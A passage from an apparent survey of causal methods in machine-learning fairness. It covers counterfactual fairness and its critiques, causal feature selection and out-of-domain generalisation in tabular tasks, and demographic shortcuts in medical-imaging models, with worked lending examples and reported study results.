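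They also found that the fair predictor is the most accurate one in an unbiased population if the bias came from selection on predictors, or if it came from selection on the label and the overall outcome rate is the same in both populations. They tested this on US census income data with an artificial protected attribute, which they created by assigning people at random to two equal groups. They gave members of one group an 80% chance of having their recorded race changed to "Other". They then introduced each bias for that group alone and trained several predictors. The table gives the predictors' accuracy on the data without the bias.

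| Bias in training data | Uses group | Ignores group | Counterfactually fair | Trained without the bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased labels | 80.3% | 81.1% | 82.0% | 86.7% |
| Selection on the label | 85.7% | 86.5% | 86.6% | 86.6% |
| Selection on predictors | 87.0% | 87.0% | 87.0% | 86.8% |

With biased labels, the fair predictor scored 77.0% on the biased data, 5.9 points below the predictor that used group. On correct labels it scored higher than that predictor, but still well below a model trained on correct labels. Elsewhere the differences were small, and ignoring the group did almost as well. As the theory predicts, for each bias the fair predictor's gap was at most 0.4 percentage points on the matching group criterion and ranged from 8 to 82 points on the other two.

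To build the fair predictor, Anthis and Veitch trained an ordinary model $f$ on the features and the group, then averaged its predictions over both groups:

$$f_{CF}(x)=P(A=1)\,f(x,1)+P(A=0)\,f(x,0)$$

Averaging needs no equations for the features, so it is far easier to use than Kusner and colleagues' method. But it is fair only if the association is purely spurious. In the income example, race adds nothing once income is known, so both terms are equal and averaging changes nothing. With the neighbourhood index, however, averaging would replace the one-point correction for Black borrowers with a half-point deduction for everyone, and the racial gap would return.

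### Whether it reduces to demographic parity

Rosenblatt and Witter argue that counterfactual fairness adds little to demographic parity. A predictor that uses only background variables independent of $A$ satisfies parity, because its predictions are also independent of $A$. Conversely, they take any predictor that satisfies parity, declare its output a background variable, and define a new predictor that returns that variable. The new predictor is counterfactually fair because $A$ does not affect the variable in this model.

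Silva disputes the second argument. Suppose a test has the same distribution in both groups, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so that predictions based on the raw score satisfy parity. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between the score a person gets and the score they would have got in the other group. If $\rho=1$, each person would have got the same score in the other group, and the predictions are counterfactually fair. If $\rho=0.5$, people who score 2 would have averaged 1 in the other group, with a standard deviation of 0.87, so their predictions would usually have been different. No dataset, even one from a randomised experiment, reveals $\rho$, because nobody takes the test as a member of both groups.

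Rosenblatt and Witter acknowledge that they allow themselves to choose the causal model. The birth-month lender could use that freedom to declare "approved" a background trait that sex does not affect, and the rule would pass. Their theorem therefore shows what model an analyst could write down, but it does not establish what would really have happened to an applicant had their sex been different. Silva concludes that parity implies counterfactual fairness only under strong causal assumptions.

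The first direction also has exceptions. A counterfactually fair model can use causes of the protected attribute, such as home region in the religion example, even though church members then have higher predicted risks on average. Path-specific versions have no simple connection to parity either.

Rosenblatt and Witter's practical challenge is harder to dismiss. They rescaled ordinary predictions so that each group had the same average and spread. This required no causal model, and its error on the law-school data was 0.919, lower than the 0.936 at Level 2. Rescaling also preserved the ranking within each group, whereas the counterfactual methods considerably reordered a sample of 40 Black men. Rosenblatt and Witter consider a stable ranking important for trust. Silva replies that law-school grades are noisy, so any two reasonable predictors will rank students differently, and that there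 is no reason to preserve the ranking of a predictor one already considers unfair. An analyst has grounds to prefer the Level 2 ranking if they accept its causal graph. Otherwise, rescaling is a simpler way to get equal distributions.

### Policies that lose on every stated aim

*Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues, 2022) examines what happens when an institution bases its decisions on such criteria. It considers a college that can admit a fixed share of applicants and cares about how many students graduate and how many come from an underrepresented group. The paper proves that, for almost every distribution of applicants, a policy satisfying counterfactual fairness, or one of several related causal criteria, is "strongly Pareto dominated". This means there is another policy that everyone at the college would prefer, however they weigh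 the two aims.

In their simulation of 100,000 applicants, where the college sees only race and a test score, counterfactual fairness required a lottery that gave everyone the same chance of admission. The lender in the earlier example, who sees only race and whether income is high or low, faces the same problem. Suppose that 60% of White and 40% of Black applicants have high incomes, and that applicants would keep the same income rank within their racial group if their race were different.

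Every Black applicant with a high income would then also have had a high income if White, so approval rates for high incomes must be equal across races. Every White applicant with a low income would have had a low income if Black, so rates for low incomes must be equal too. But a third of Black applicants with low incomes would have had high incomes if White. If $h$ and $l$ are the approval rates for high and low incomes, fairness to this group requires

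$$l=\tfrac13h+\tfrac23l$$

which means $l=h$. The lender has to ignore income. If it also recorded age, and race did not affect age, it could approve people by age alone.

Nilforoshan and colleagues acknowledge an exception. If race shifted every test score by the same constant, the college could satisfy the criterion by using a separate cut-off for each race. Kusner and colleagues make this sort of assumption at Level 3, and the same assumption kept the example with the \$10,000 income gap from ending in a lottery. Nilforoshan and colleagues think such constant effects are rare in practice, since race probably affects test scores differently for different people.

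Silva treats counterfactual fairness as a filter on information that a college can combine with other goals. For example, the college could predict grades fairly and then reserve places for students from certain backgrounds. In Silva's view, it is a misunderstanding to expect the criterion alone to produce Pareto-optimal decisions. This is a reasonable answer for predictions, but the lottery remains if the final decision must also be counterfactually fair and the college is unsure how each student would have scored.

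The dominance theorem also applies only to people who judge a policy by its results. The better policies typically set different cut-offs by race, and someone who objects to that in itself may prefer a policy with fewer graduates and less diversity. Nilforoshan and colleagues prove a similar result for ordinary equalised odds, so the problem is not specific to causal criteria.

### What the analyst has to know

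The equations behind a counterfactual are mostly untestable. Kusner and colleagues say that infinitely many sets of equations fit the same data, even when the data include experiments on every variable. They advise treating a causal model as provisional and have proposed training a predictor to be approximately fair under several competing models at once.

Unmeasured confounding is one way to get the equations wrong, and Kilbertus, Ball and colleagues studied how sensitive counterfactual fairness is to it in 2020. In the example of the \$10,000 income gap, suppose being Black lowers income by only \$4,000, and the rest of the gap arises because the lender's Black applicants come mostly from a low-wage region, which the lender does not record. The lender attributes the whole gap to race, and its model assigns a Black applicant who earns \$50,000 a risk of 17.5%. Had that person been White,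 they would have earned \$54,000, which is \$1,000 below the White average, and the model would have assigned them 20.5%, so the prediction still depends on race. Average predictions are equal in both groups, so a test of demographic parity would not reveal the error.

Selection causes a similar problem. Silva discusses an example by Fawkes, Evans and Sejdinovic (2022) about law-school applicants with a severe disability that halves the time they can study. Those who manage to apply are probably exceptional, but counterfactuals computed from applicants' records can make them look like average applicants without the disability. Silva replies that the analyst can assume the disability never raises a score, so that a disabled applicant ranks at least as high as another applicant with the same score. That works, but the assumption comes from the analyst's knowledge of disability rather than from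 the applicants' records.

When the data do not determine a counterfactual effect, an analyst may still be able to calculate bounds on it. *PC-Fairness* (2019) derives such bounds for path-specific effects. These bounds can show that a model is unfair under every set of equations consistent with the data and graph, but wide bounds do not settle whether the model is fair.

All of this assumes that the graph is known. Valério, Zerva and colleagues (2025) note in *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty* that ten variables allow about $4.2\times10^{18}$ possible graphs, and they propose auditing a classifier under many plausible ones. The analyst states what they know, for example that income cannot affect race. An algorithm then searches for graphs that fit the data and repeats this on many random resamples. For each graph, the audit fits equations, computes everyone's counterfactual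 and counts how many decisions change. The spread of these counts shows how much the audit's result depends on the graph.

In a simulation with a protected attribute and two features, the search without prior knowledge returned 327 graphs, including repeats. Specifying that the protected attribute comes before both features reduced this to 109 and lowered the average variance of a logistic regression's counterfactual scores from 0.0126 to 0.0006. On COMPAS and the census income data, Valério and colleagues report that the method identified well-known biases with high confidence, even with minimal prior knowledge.

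However, a narrow range does not prove that the graphs are right. When Valério and colleagues forbade any arrow from the protected attribute to the first feature, the variance fell further, to 0.0001, and fewer decisions changed. The audit's result became more certain because this assumption removed one of the effects the audit was meant to measure. The search algorithm also assumes that the data contain no selection or hidden common causes, and lending records may well have both.

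FairPFN (Robertson, Hollmann and colleagues, 2025) replaces the hand-written causal model with a neural network trained on synthetic datasets. Each dataset comes from a randomly generated causal model, which can also generate the outcomes that would have occurred without the protected attribute's effects. The network learns to predict those outcomes from the biased data. A lender can then supply its own table and mark the protected attribute without drawing a causal graph.

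This saves work, but it cannot supply missing causal information. In Silva's test-score example, a world with $\rho=1$ and a world with $\rho=0.5$ produce identical data, so FairPFN would make the same predictions in both. Where the data do not determine the answer, its predictions depend on which synthetic models it was trained on.

### Whether race and sex can be switched

Even a complete causal graph may not settle what a counterfactual about race means. Anthis and Veitch describe Bob, a Black defendant whom a judge or algorithm rates as high-risk, and ask, without answering, what it would mean for him to be White. He might have been born to White parents, or his parents might themselves have been born to White parents. He might have grown up in the same mostly Black neighbourhood or in a different one. His school, job history and arrest record would differ between these versions, so his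 risk score might too.

*What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, 2020) argues that the difficulty goes beyond ambiguity. Kohler-Hausmann had criticised counterfactual accounts of racial discrimination in a 2019 law review article. The joint paper focuses on modularity, the assumption that one can change any single mechanism in a causal graph without changing the others. In the usual graph of the Berkeley case, sex affects department choice, and both affect admission. To separate the direct effect of sex from its effect through department choice, an analyst imagines changing sex on the application form while holding department choice fixed, or changing how sex affects department choice while "sex" stays the same.

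Hu and Kohler-Hausmann deny that sex would stay the same without its supposed effects. They argue that many of these, such as which subjects people expect women to study, are part of what it is to be a woman in a given society. Without them, the node labelled "sex" refers only to a bodily trait, comparable to having size 8 feet. Sex discrimination is a distinctive wrong because of the category's social meaning, so a graph that separates the trait from that meaning leaves out what makes the discrimination wrong. They suggest diagramming what constitutes a social group to help people debate which practices treat its members unfairly.

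Kusner and colleagues consider it counterproductive to deny that race and sex can be causes. They treat a change of race as shorthand for a bundle of more specific changes, each of which might be possible even if nobody could make them all at once. For example, an experimenter can easily change the race that an employer perceives by putting a different name on a job application, as in paired-résumé studies. Nilforoshan and colleagues also suggest that studying perceived race can sometimes avoid the problem. Silva dismisses the argument that race cannot be a cause because it has many components, calling it an "old favorite zombie".

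Silva's remark does not fully answer Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, who object that the components and the category are not related as cause and effect. The disagreement matters much less when a lender asks whether a different name on an application would have changed a loan officer's decision than when an analyst claims that a particular Black applicant would have earned \$10,000 more if White. Both sides can agree on what changing the name involves. For the earnings claim, the analyst has to decide whether "White" includes different parents, another school or a different neighbourhood, and the size of the correction depends on that choice.

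*A New Paradigm for Counterfactual Reasoning in Fairness and Recourse* (2024) develops alternative counterfactual criteria that do not intervene on protected attributes such as race or sex, and compares them with the original criteria on the law-school data. The two kinds can have different implications for the same predictor, so a lender that switches to the newer kind adopts a different standard of fairness.

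## Training only on causal features in tabular prediction

Counterfactual fairness requires equations for how the protected attribute affects the other inputs. A much simpler way to use causal knowledge is to keep only the features that cause the outcome and train an ordinary model on them. The lender in the earlier examples would keep debt burden, drop the neighbourhood index and run the same regression.

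An expert can choose the features, or a causal discovery algorithm can try to infer them from the data. *Scoping review of methodology for aiding generalisability and transportability* (2024) describes two versions of the expert approach in clinical prediction. One team kept only the outcome's causes, while another selected the outcome's "Markov boundary", which also includes its effects. The two versions can treat demographics very differently.

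### Direct causes and the Markov boundary

A direct cause has an arrow straight into the outcome in the causal graph. The Markov boundary $B(Y)$ is the smallest set of columns that makes all the others redundant for predicting $Y$. Wan, Gorantla and colleagues (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly of Markov Boundary*, give the standard definition:

$$Y\perp X_{\text{rest}}\mid B(Y),\qquad B(Y)=\mathrm{Pa}(Y)\cup \mathrm{Ch}(Y)\cup \mathrm{Sp}(Y)$$

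Here $\mathrm{Pa}(Y)$ contains the outcome's direct causes, $\mathrm{Ch}(Y)$ its direct effects, and $\mathrm{Sp}(Y)$ the other direct causes of those effects. Effects belong in the boundary because they are evidence about the outcome, as a cough is evidence of flu. The other causes belong because they change how strong that evidence is, as when a cough is weaker evidence of flu in a smoker.

In the lender's graph, debt burden is the only direct cause of arrears, and both arrears and race affect the neighbourhood index. The Markov boundary of arrears contains debt, the index and race, even though race has no effect on arrears. The table uses the equations from the first section with $\sigma^2=10$ and two groups of equal size. Black borrowers again score one point higher on the index at any given level of arrears.

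| Columns kept | Squared error on the lender's file | Squared error once the index loses its link to arrears | Extra arrears predicted for a Black borrower with the same debts and arrears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debt (direct causes) | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Debt and index | 0.91 | 35.6 | 0.91 |
| Debt, index and race (Markov boundary) | 0.70 | 36.6 | 0 |

The boundary gives the best predictions on the file and closes the racial gap, but it fails as badly as the race-blind regression when addresses stop reflecting arrears. Using debt alone avoids both the gap and this failure, but its error is much larger on data like the file.

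### Sixteen tasks with real changes of environment

Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, tested whether models that use only causes of the outcome generalize better to new environments. They used 16 yes-or-no prediction tasks in health, employment, education, public benefits and politics. Each dataset has a natural division, so they could train on one part and test on another. The table shows seven of the tasks.

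| Outcome | Training environment | Test environment | All features | Arguably causal | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High income | Eight US census divisions | New England | 23 | 15 | 4 |
| Unemployment | High school diploma or more | No diploma | 26 | 21 | 11 |
| Public health insurance | No disability | Disability | 19 | 16 | 8 |
| Voting | Rest of the US | South | 54 | 36 | 8 |
| Diabetes | White | Other racial groups | 25 | 17 | 4 |
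| Death in hospital | Other insurance | Medicare | 7,491 | 1,445 | 5 |
| Household income at least three times the poverty line | US citizens | Non-citizens | 54 | 43 | 15 |

Nastl and Hardt sorted the features using published research, government sources and advice from a medical practitioner. They called a feature causal only if it almost certainly affects the outcome and it is hard to argue that the outcome affects it. The wider "arguably causal" set adds features whose effect on the outcome is plausible but uncertain, and features that might both affect the outcome and be affected by it. In five tasks they also identified anti-causal features, which are effects of the outcome.

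The income task is to predict whether an employed adult earns at least \$56,000, using 1.66 million records from a census survey. Its four causal features are age, sex, race and place of birth. Education, occupation and working hours are only arguably causal. Education, for example, can also depend on income, because people need money to pay for college. The three anti-causal features are buying private health insurance, receiving Medicaid and looking for work. The other five features include marital status and insurance through an employer.

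For each set of features, Nastl and Hardt trained many kinds of model, including boosted decision trees and neural networks, and chose settings using held-out data from the training environment. In their plots for the income task, always guessing the more common outcome gives about 60% accuracy in New England, and using all the features gives about 80%. Removing marital status significantly reduced accuracy there, although they knew of no research showing that it causes income.

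In all 16 tasks, models with all the features had the highest accuracy in both the training and test environments, up to error bars, and models with the arguably causal features did at least as well as those with only the causal features. In seven tasks, the causal models did little better than predicting the majority outcome. Across the tasks, the causal models also tended to lose more accuracy between the training and test environments. The drop was significantly smaller with all the features in seven tasks. It was smaller with the causal features only for deaths in hospital, because that model predicted that every patient would survive.

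Some of these comparisons were close to ties, so the qualifier "up to error bars" matters. For diabetes, the plotted test accuracies all lie within about one percentage point of each other. This is better evidence that restricting a model to causal features does not help than that it does much harm.

Features that are effects of the outcome were the most likely to fail. On their own, they predicted no better than a constant in the training environment, and in two of the five tasks they did extremely badly in the new environment. Yet adding them to the causal features improved accuracy in the new environment in all five tasks.

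Nastl and Hardt also tried IRM, risk extrapolation and three related methods on the eight tasks with enough training environments. None improved on an ordinary model trained on the arguably causal features. In three of these tasks, IRM's accuracy was indistinguishable from that of models trained on the causal selections. IRM may have found similar features or simply predicted poorly.

To check whether they had sorted some features wrongly, the researchers removed causal features one at a time, added single features to the arguably causal set, and tried 500 random subsets of features in each of 14 tasks. The random subsets were a small sample, since the income task alone has about eight million. Almost none of the sets they tried beat the full feature set. The exception was a task predicting whether pupils answer a question correctly in an online learning program, where some subsets did better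 in new schools. All of those subsets left out the skill the question tested, even though it plainly affects whether pupils answer correctly. The mix of skills differed sharply between the training and test schools.

### Letting an algorithm choose the features

Causal discovery algorithms try to infer from the data which columns cause which, for instance by testing which columns become independent once others are held fixed. In Nastl and Hardt's tasks, they usually found no causes. The PC algorithm, a classic method, identified causes in four of 14 tasks. For diabetes, it classified high blood pressure as a cause, but Nastl and Hardt consider it an effect. A newer algorithm, run on a sample of 1,000 records, identified being born in South Dakota as the only cause of unemployment.

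Nastl and Hardt could run the invariance test of Peters and colleagues on six tasks. It found causes in one and rejected the model in four others, which normally means that no set of features had a stable relation to the outcome. If so, the assumption behind the approach did not hold in those four datasets, at least for the features recorded.

Wan and colleagues measured how much knowing the true Markov boundary improves prediction, separately from the difficulty of finding it. They generated 3,450 artificial tasks with known graphs, each with 1,000 cases and between 40 and 1,000 columns. Restricting a model to the true boundary reduced its typical error by 35% for ridge regression and by 12% for TabPFN, a neural network pretrained on synthetic tables. The reduction was only 4% for XGBoost, which builds decision trees and already ignores many useless columns.

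The benefit comes from having fewer quantities to estimate. For ordinary linear regression with $F$ columns, $k$ of them in the boundary, $n$ cases and noise variance $\sigma^2$, using every column adds roughly

$$\frac{\sigma^2(F-k)}{n}$$

to the squared error. With 23 columns and more than a million records, as in the income task, this is around a thousandth of one percent of the noise variance. Nastl and Hardt's models therefore had almost nothing to gain from a shorter list. Wan and colleagues also used the same graph for training and testing, so their gains come from less noise rather than from avoiding shortcuts.

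Estimated boundaries were much less useful than true ones. With 200 columns, training on the columns one algorithm selected beat training on the full table in 98.9% of tasks for ridge regression but in only 37.4% for TabPFN. Another algorithm missed about half of the boundary at that size. Omitting a relevant column harms prediction more than keeping a redundant one, and collecting more cases does not make up for the omission.

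### Why the causes alone did worse

The theory behind causal selection assumes that the table contains every direct cause of the outcome. Nastl and Hardt doubt that real tables meet such assumptions. *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection* (Zuo and Wang, 2026) shows that when one cause is missing, it can be better to keep non-causal features than to drop them.

In their example, the outcome has one recorded cause and one unrecorded cause, and another recorded feature reflects both causes without affecting the outcome. For a lender, the outcome might be arrears ($Y$), the recorded cause debt ($D$), the unrecorded cause job insecurity ($J$) and the other feature cash savings ($V$), if people in insecure jobs save more as a precaution and people with debts save less. With these labels, the equations are:

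$$Y=D+J+\text{noise},\qquad V=J-D+\text{noise}$$

Debt, job insecurity and the two noise terms are independent, each with variance 1. A regression on both recorded columns gives $1.5D+0.5V$, because savings are correlated with job insecurity. If the lender fits its rules before anything changes, the expected squared errors are as follows.

| What changes later | Debt alone | Debt and savings |
|---|---|---|
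| Nothing | 2 | 1.5 |
| Average job insecurity rises by 2 | 6 | 2.5 |
| Average savings rise by 2 for an unrelated reason | 2 | 2.5 |

The rule with the non-causal feature does far better when the hidden cause shifts, and somewhat worse when the feature itself shifts. Zuo and Wang therefore propose choosing features separately for each environment, based on the distribution of its inputs. If savings become much noisier, for example, their method can detect the extra spread and drop savings. The method beat fixed selections in simulations and two applications, though the gains on census income data were small. Zuo and Wang acknowledge that it can't distinguish between environments whose inputs have the same distribution. For example, the last two rows of the table produce exactly the same distribution of debt and savings, so nobody could tell from new applicants' data which rule to use.

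*When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, 2025) gives a related explanation of Nastl and Hardt's results, in which the hidden variable affects both the inputs and the outcome. Suppose people borrow more in regions with plenty of secure jobs, and those regions also have fewer defaults. Debt could then raise the risk of default within every region but appear to lower it in the pooled data. A model that used only debt would learn the wrong sign for its effect. In the paper's simulation of this kind, both IRM and ordinary regression learned the wrong sign, but adding information about each environment corrected it.

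Another reply is that the changes in these datasets were too mild to harm models that rely on shortcuts. Zuo and Wang cite Salaudeen and colleagues (2025), who argue that many benchmarks favour ERM for this reason. A severe enough change does harm such models, as in a simulation in *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) where a spurious colour agrees with the label in 98% of training cases and 2% of test cases. ERM's accuracy falls from about 99% to 14%, while a model that uses only the causal feature stays near 85%.

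Judging by those figures, ERM was right almost every time when colour agreed with the label and about 12% of the time when it did not. If those rates held at other levels of agreement, ERM would remain the more accurate model until agreement fell from 98% to about 83%. In Nastl and Hardt's own simulations, the causal features also did best only when the change in the data was large and confined to the outcome's effects.

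Nastl and Hardt conclude that advocates of causal methods now have to produce real datasets where the methods succeed. One candidate they mention involves a model for deciding which pneumonia patients doctors could safely treat at home. Patients with asthma had a lower death rate in the training data because hospitals sent them to intensive care, so the model could have scored them as safer to send home. Keeping only causal features would probably not prevent this, because asthma did affect survival through the treatment it led to, so the analyst would also have to model the treatment.

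### The protected attributes that survive selection

A feature that improves accuracy in a new region can still be a demographic shortcut if the link between group and outcome is similar there, so Nastl and Hardt's results do not show that using every column is fair. A more basic problem is that their lists of causal features cast doubt on whether causal selection removes demographics.

| Outcome | Features kept as causal |
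|---|---|
| High income | Age, sex, race, place of birth |
| Unemployment | Age, sex, race, place of birth, ancestry, whether native-born, five measures of disability |
| Public health insurance | Age, sex, race, ancestry, whether native-born, difficulty with hearing, sight or cognition |
| High blood pressure | Age, sex, race, past smoking, diabetes |
| Diabetes | Sex, education, past smoking, marital status |

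Race or ethnicity is on the list of causal features in at least seven of the 16 tasks, and sex is in at least eight. In the income, unemployment and public insurance tasks, a lender or employer might regard every causal feature as a protected attribute, and removing them all would leave nothing to train on.

These lists follow from the rule for choosing causes. Nastl and Hardt count race and sex as causes of income because discrimination produces wage gaps. Both pass the test for reverse causation because income cannot change them, while education and occupation fail because income can affect them. The strict selection therefore drops education and occupation, the features an employer could most easily defend using, and keeps race and sex, which it could not defend.

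The effect on predictions can be extreme. Suppose that 60% of White people and 40% of Black people have high incomes, as in the earlier mediated-effect example. A classifier given only race will predict a high income for every White person and for no Black person, which turns a 20-point difference into a 100-point difference. It would make the same predictions in any region where most White people and a minority of Black people have high incomes, so it might well pass an invariance test.

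Accuracy in a new environment is also a poor guide to how a model treats different groups, even when the environments are racial groups. In the diabetes task, a model that predicts nobody has diabetes is about 4.7 points less accurate for the other racial groups than for White people, because a larger share of them have the disease. But it makes the same prediction for everyone, so it satisfies both demographic parity and equalised odds. A model can also be equally accurate for two groups and still treat them differently. If 10% of one group and 20% of another are sick, a model that misses every sick person in the first group and half of those in the second, with no false alarms, is 90% accurate in both.

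Moraffah, Sheth and colleagues (2024) are more optimistic about fairness in *Causal Feature Selection for Responsible Machine Learning*. In their hiring example, ordinary feature selection favours a degree from a prestigious university because many successful employees have one. Causal selection would instead identify the skills that make people good at the job. That works if the employer has recorded those skills. Otherwise, prestige may be the best available stand-in for them, and dropping it reduces accuracy for the reason Zuo and Wang describe.

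Moraffah and colleagues also define causal feature selection as finding the Markov boundary, which they call the Markov blanket. Under this definition, the lender keeps the neighbourhood index, which preserves the racial gap if the lender has deleted the race column.

Adding features that stand in for hidden causes carries a similar risk. Race might improve predictions of default because it reflects differences in family wealth that the lender has not recorded. Reddy and colleagues warn that extracting as much information as possible within each environment can exploit sensitive information and lead to unfair predictions. They set the problem aside by considering cases where the environment reveals nothing sensitive, but a lender's regions often would reveal sensitive information.

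Feature selection can also target fairness directly. Galhotra and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Feature Selection for Algorithmic Fairness*, use conditional independence tests to find features that an analyst can add to a dataset without adding bias. Their method does not need a causal graph in advance. One test checks whether a feature is independent of the protected attribute, given the variables that the analyst accepts as legitimate. For example, a lender that accepts income as legitimate would reject the neighbourhood index if people of different races with the same income live in different places, but would keep a measure of debt that is unrelated to race among people with the same income.

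This rule excludes the index because of its link to race, whether or not the index causes default. It leaves in place the approval gap that comes through income, because the lender has declared income legitimate.

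## Medical images that reveal demographics

Causal feature selection chooses among named columns, but a chest X-ray has only pixels, and a hospital cannot delete the patient's race from them. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race from chest X-rays. The networks had an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.98 (guessing would give 0.5) on images from a dataset they had not trained on. Networks could also recognise race from CT scans and, less accurately, from mammograms. Radiologists generally believe they cannot do this themselves.

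Gichoya and colleagues could not identify which features the networks used. Body-mass index alone gave an AUROC of 0.55, and a combination of age, sex, disease and body build gave about 0.65. A network given only a ninth of the image usually did almost as well as one given the whole image. Networks also succeeded on images filtered so heavily that the team's radiologists could not tell they were X-rays. The team therefore doubts that anyone could make a diagnostic model "colourblind" by editing its images.

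Race may be harder to recognise in other kinds of image. In *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, networks predicted age and sex accurately from ultrasound videos of the heart, including videos from other institutions. Their predictions of race were less accurate and did not transfer well between institutions. The experiments suggest that these networks predicted race from other differences between the groups of patients.

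Race recognition raised concern partly because diagnostic networks were already known to perform differently across demographic groups. Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, studied underdiagnosis, or wrongly calling a sick patient healthy. Gichoya and colleagues cite that study's finding that underdiagnosis was more common for Black and female patients than for White and male ones, and suggest that networks "appear to make use of" their ability to recognise race. But Gichoya and colleagues trained their own networks to predict race rather than disease, so their experiments cannot show whether diagnostic networks use race.

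### Encoding, use and shortcuts

An image can reveal a patient's race or age without the diagnostic network using a demographic shortcut. For a shortcut to exist, the network's internal features must encode the attribute, its diagnoses must depend on that information, and the dependence must come from a spurious link rather than biology.

Encoding is the easiest of these to test. Researchers freeze a trained diagnostic network and train a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict the attribute from the network's features. In *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* (2023), Brown, Tomasev and colleagues did this with networks trained to detect pleural effusion, which is fluid around the lungs. The probe's estimates of patients' ages were off by 11.9 years on average, compared with 13.6 years for guessing the average age for everyone and 6.4 years for a network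 trained specifically to predict age. The diagnostic network had therefore encoded some information about age, although it was not trained to predict it.

To test whether a model's diagnosis depends on demographic information, researchers have to change how much of it the features contain and see whether the predictions change. Even if they do, the model may not be using a shortcut. Glaucoma and ageing both alter the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye, so removing signs of age from a retinal photograph could also remove signs of glaucoma.

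### Shortcut testing

Brown and colleagues vary the encoding by giving a network two outputs, one for disease and one for age, which share the same features. If $\theta$ stands for the parameters that produce those features, each training step is roughly

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta-\eta\big(\nabla_\theta L_{\text{disease}}+s\,\nabla_\theta L_{\text{age}}\big)$$

where $L$ is the loss on each task and $\eta$ is the step size. A positive $s$ makes the features more informative about age, and a negative $s$ makes them less so. The team tried 25 values of $s$, training five networks with each. They then measured how much each network's error rates changed with patients' age, which is a version of equalised odds. If networks that encode more age are also less fair, the test indicates a shortcut.

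They ran the test on the original effusion data, on a version that balanced the ages of patients with and without effusion, and on a version that widened the age difference. They also tested the acne diagnoses of a network that identifies skin conditions.

| Task and training data | Age difference between patients with and without the condition | Correlation between age encoding and unfairness |
|---|---|---|
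| Effusion, balanced ages | About 0 years | −0.12 (not significant) |
| Effusion, original data | 3 years | 0.22 |
| Effusion, widened age difference | 11 years | 0.67 |
| Acne | 19 years | 0.18 (not significant) |

The effusion results match what a shortcut would produce, since the correlation grows as the link between age and disease strengthens. They also show that how well a network encodes age is, on its own, a poor guide to its fairness. Among networks whose features predicted age about equally well, error rates changed by 1.6% per decade of age after training on the balanced data, and by 47% after training on the data with the widened difference. Balancing did not reduce overall accuracy.

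A similar test for race, on networks that detect enlarged hearts, gave a correlation of 0.47. Some of the altered networks were fairer than the original and just as accurate, so the original's unfairness was apparently not necessary for its accuracy.

The acne result is harder to interpret. The network was much worse at recognising acne in older patients, but Brown and colleagues conclude that a shortcut was probably not the main reason. The correlation was 0.18 for acne (p = 0.07) and 0.22 for effusion (p = 0.02). These results are too similar to support opposite conclusions with much confidence.

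The test also cannot fully separate a shortcut from sensible use of age. If older patients have more disease, a network that takes this into account will tend to flag more healthy older people and miss more sick younger ones, so its error rates will depend on how much age it encodes. Brown and colleagues therefore define a shortcut as an attribute's influence that affects fairness without considerably improving accuracy, and they leave the user to decide what "considerably" means.

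### Comparing patients of the same age and sex

Sharma (2026), in *Shortcut or Overlap?*, instead compares sick and healthy patients who have the same demographics. The study covers six foundation models, which are large pretrained networks that turn an image into a list of numbers. Three are for retinal photographs (RETFound, Dual-IFM and a version of DINOv2) and three are for chest X-rays (RAD-DINO and two versions of DINOv2). Sharma trained a simple classifier to predict disease from each model's numbers.

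The next step was to remove age and sex. The difference between the average list for women and the average list for men gives a direction $d$, scaled to length 1. Replacing each patient's list $x$ with

$$\tilde x=x-(x\cdot d)\,d$$

removes all variation along that direction. Sharma did the same for age, using the difference between patients aged 60 or over and younger ones, then retrained the disease classifier and recorded how much its AUROC fell.

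That fall could reflect a shortcut, or an overlap in which disease changes the image in some of the same ways as age or sex. To distinguish them, Sharma paired each sick patient with a healthy patient of the same sex and within two years of the same age, and repeated the procedure on the pairs alone. Age and sex hardly predict disease in this matched data, so a shortcut should no longer help, but if there is an overlap, removing the directions should still cause a fall. Removing any two directions can lose some information, so Sharma subtracted the fall caused by removing directions calculated from randomly shuffled ages and sexes, and averaged the results over 20 pairings.

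The table gives the largest loss of AUROC among the three models tested on each task.

| Task | Loss, all patients | Excess loss after matching on age | Excess loss after matching on age and sex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glaucoma, ODIR-5K dataset | 0.022 | 0.008 | Under 0.001 |
| Glaucoma, PAPILA dataset | 0.090 | None | Not tested |
| Enlarged heart | 0.026 | 0.008 | Under 0.001 |
| Effusion | 0.022 | Under 0.001 | Under 0.001 |

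Sharma concludes that shortcuts best explain the loss in all 12 combinations of task and model. In four of them, an analyst who matched only on age would have attributed part of the loss to biology when that part came from sex.

The evidence is stronger for chest X-rays than for retinal images. To check that the test could detect an overlap, Sharma created one by shifting sick patients' numbers along the age direction. A shift of a quarter of a standard deviation produced an excess loss of 0.010 for enlarged hearts but only 0.004 for glaucoma. False alarms in other checks reached 0.005, so the test could easily miss a modest overlap in retinal images. PAPILA also had only 79 matched pairs, too few to match on sex too.

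Sharma's "shortcut" also covers more than spurious links, since it includes any use of an association between age and disease in the dataset, even one that holds for patients everywhere. In PAPILA the healthy volunteers were younger than the patients, which exaggerates whatever real link exists between age and glaucoma. Enlarged hearts may well be more common in older people at most hospitals, and if so, it could be correct for a model to use age.

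Further training can strengthen this dependence without changing AUROC, the usual measure of accuracy. When Sharma partly retrained RETFound on PAPILA, AUROC stayed at about 0.83, but the correlation between age and glaucoma score among healthy eyes rose from 0.26 to between 0.47 and 0.50. On the larger ODIR-5K dataset, AUROC rose from 0.83 to 0.91, while the correlation rose only from 0.11 to 0.15.

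Removing the direction that encodes age from a model's features does not necessarily remove the information about age. After Sharma removed the age direction from RETFound's features on ODIR-5K, simple probes could no longer detect age, but a small neural network could still predict whether patients were 60 or over with an AUROC of about 0.72, almost the same as before.

### How the image was taken

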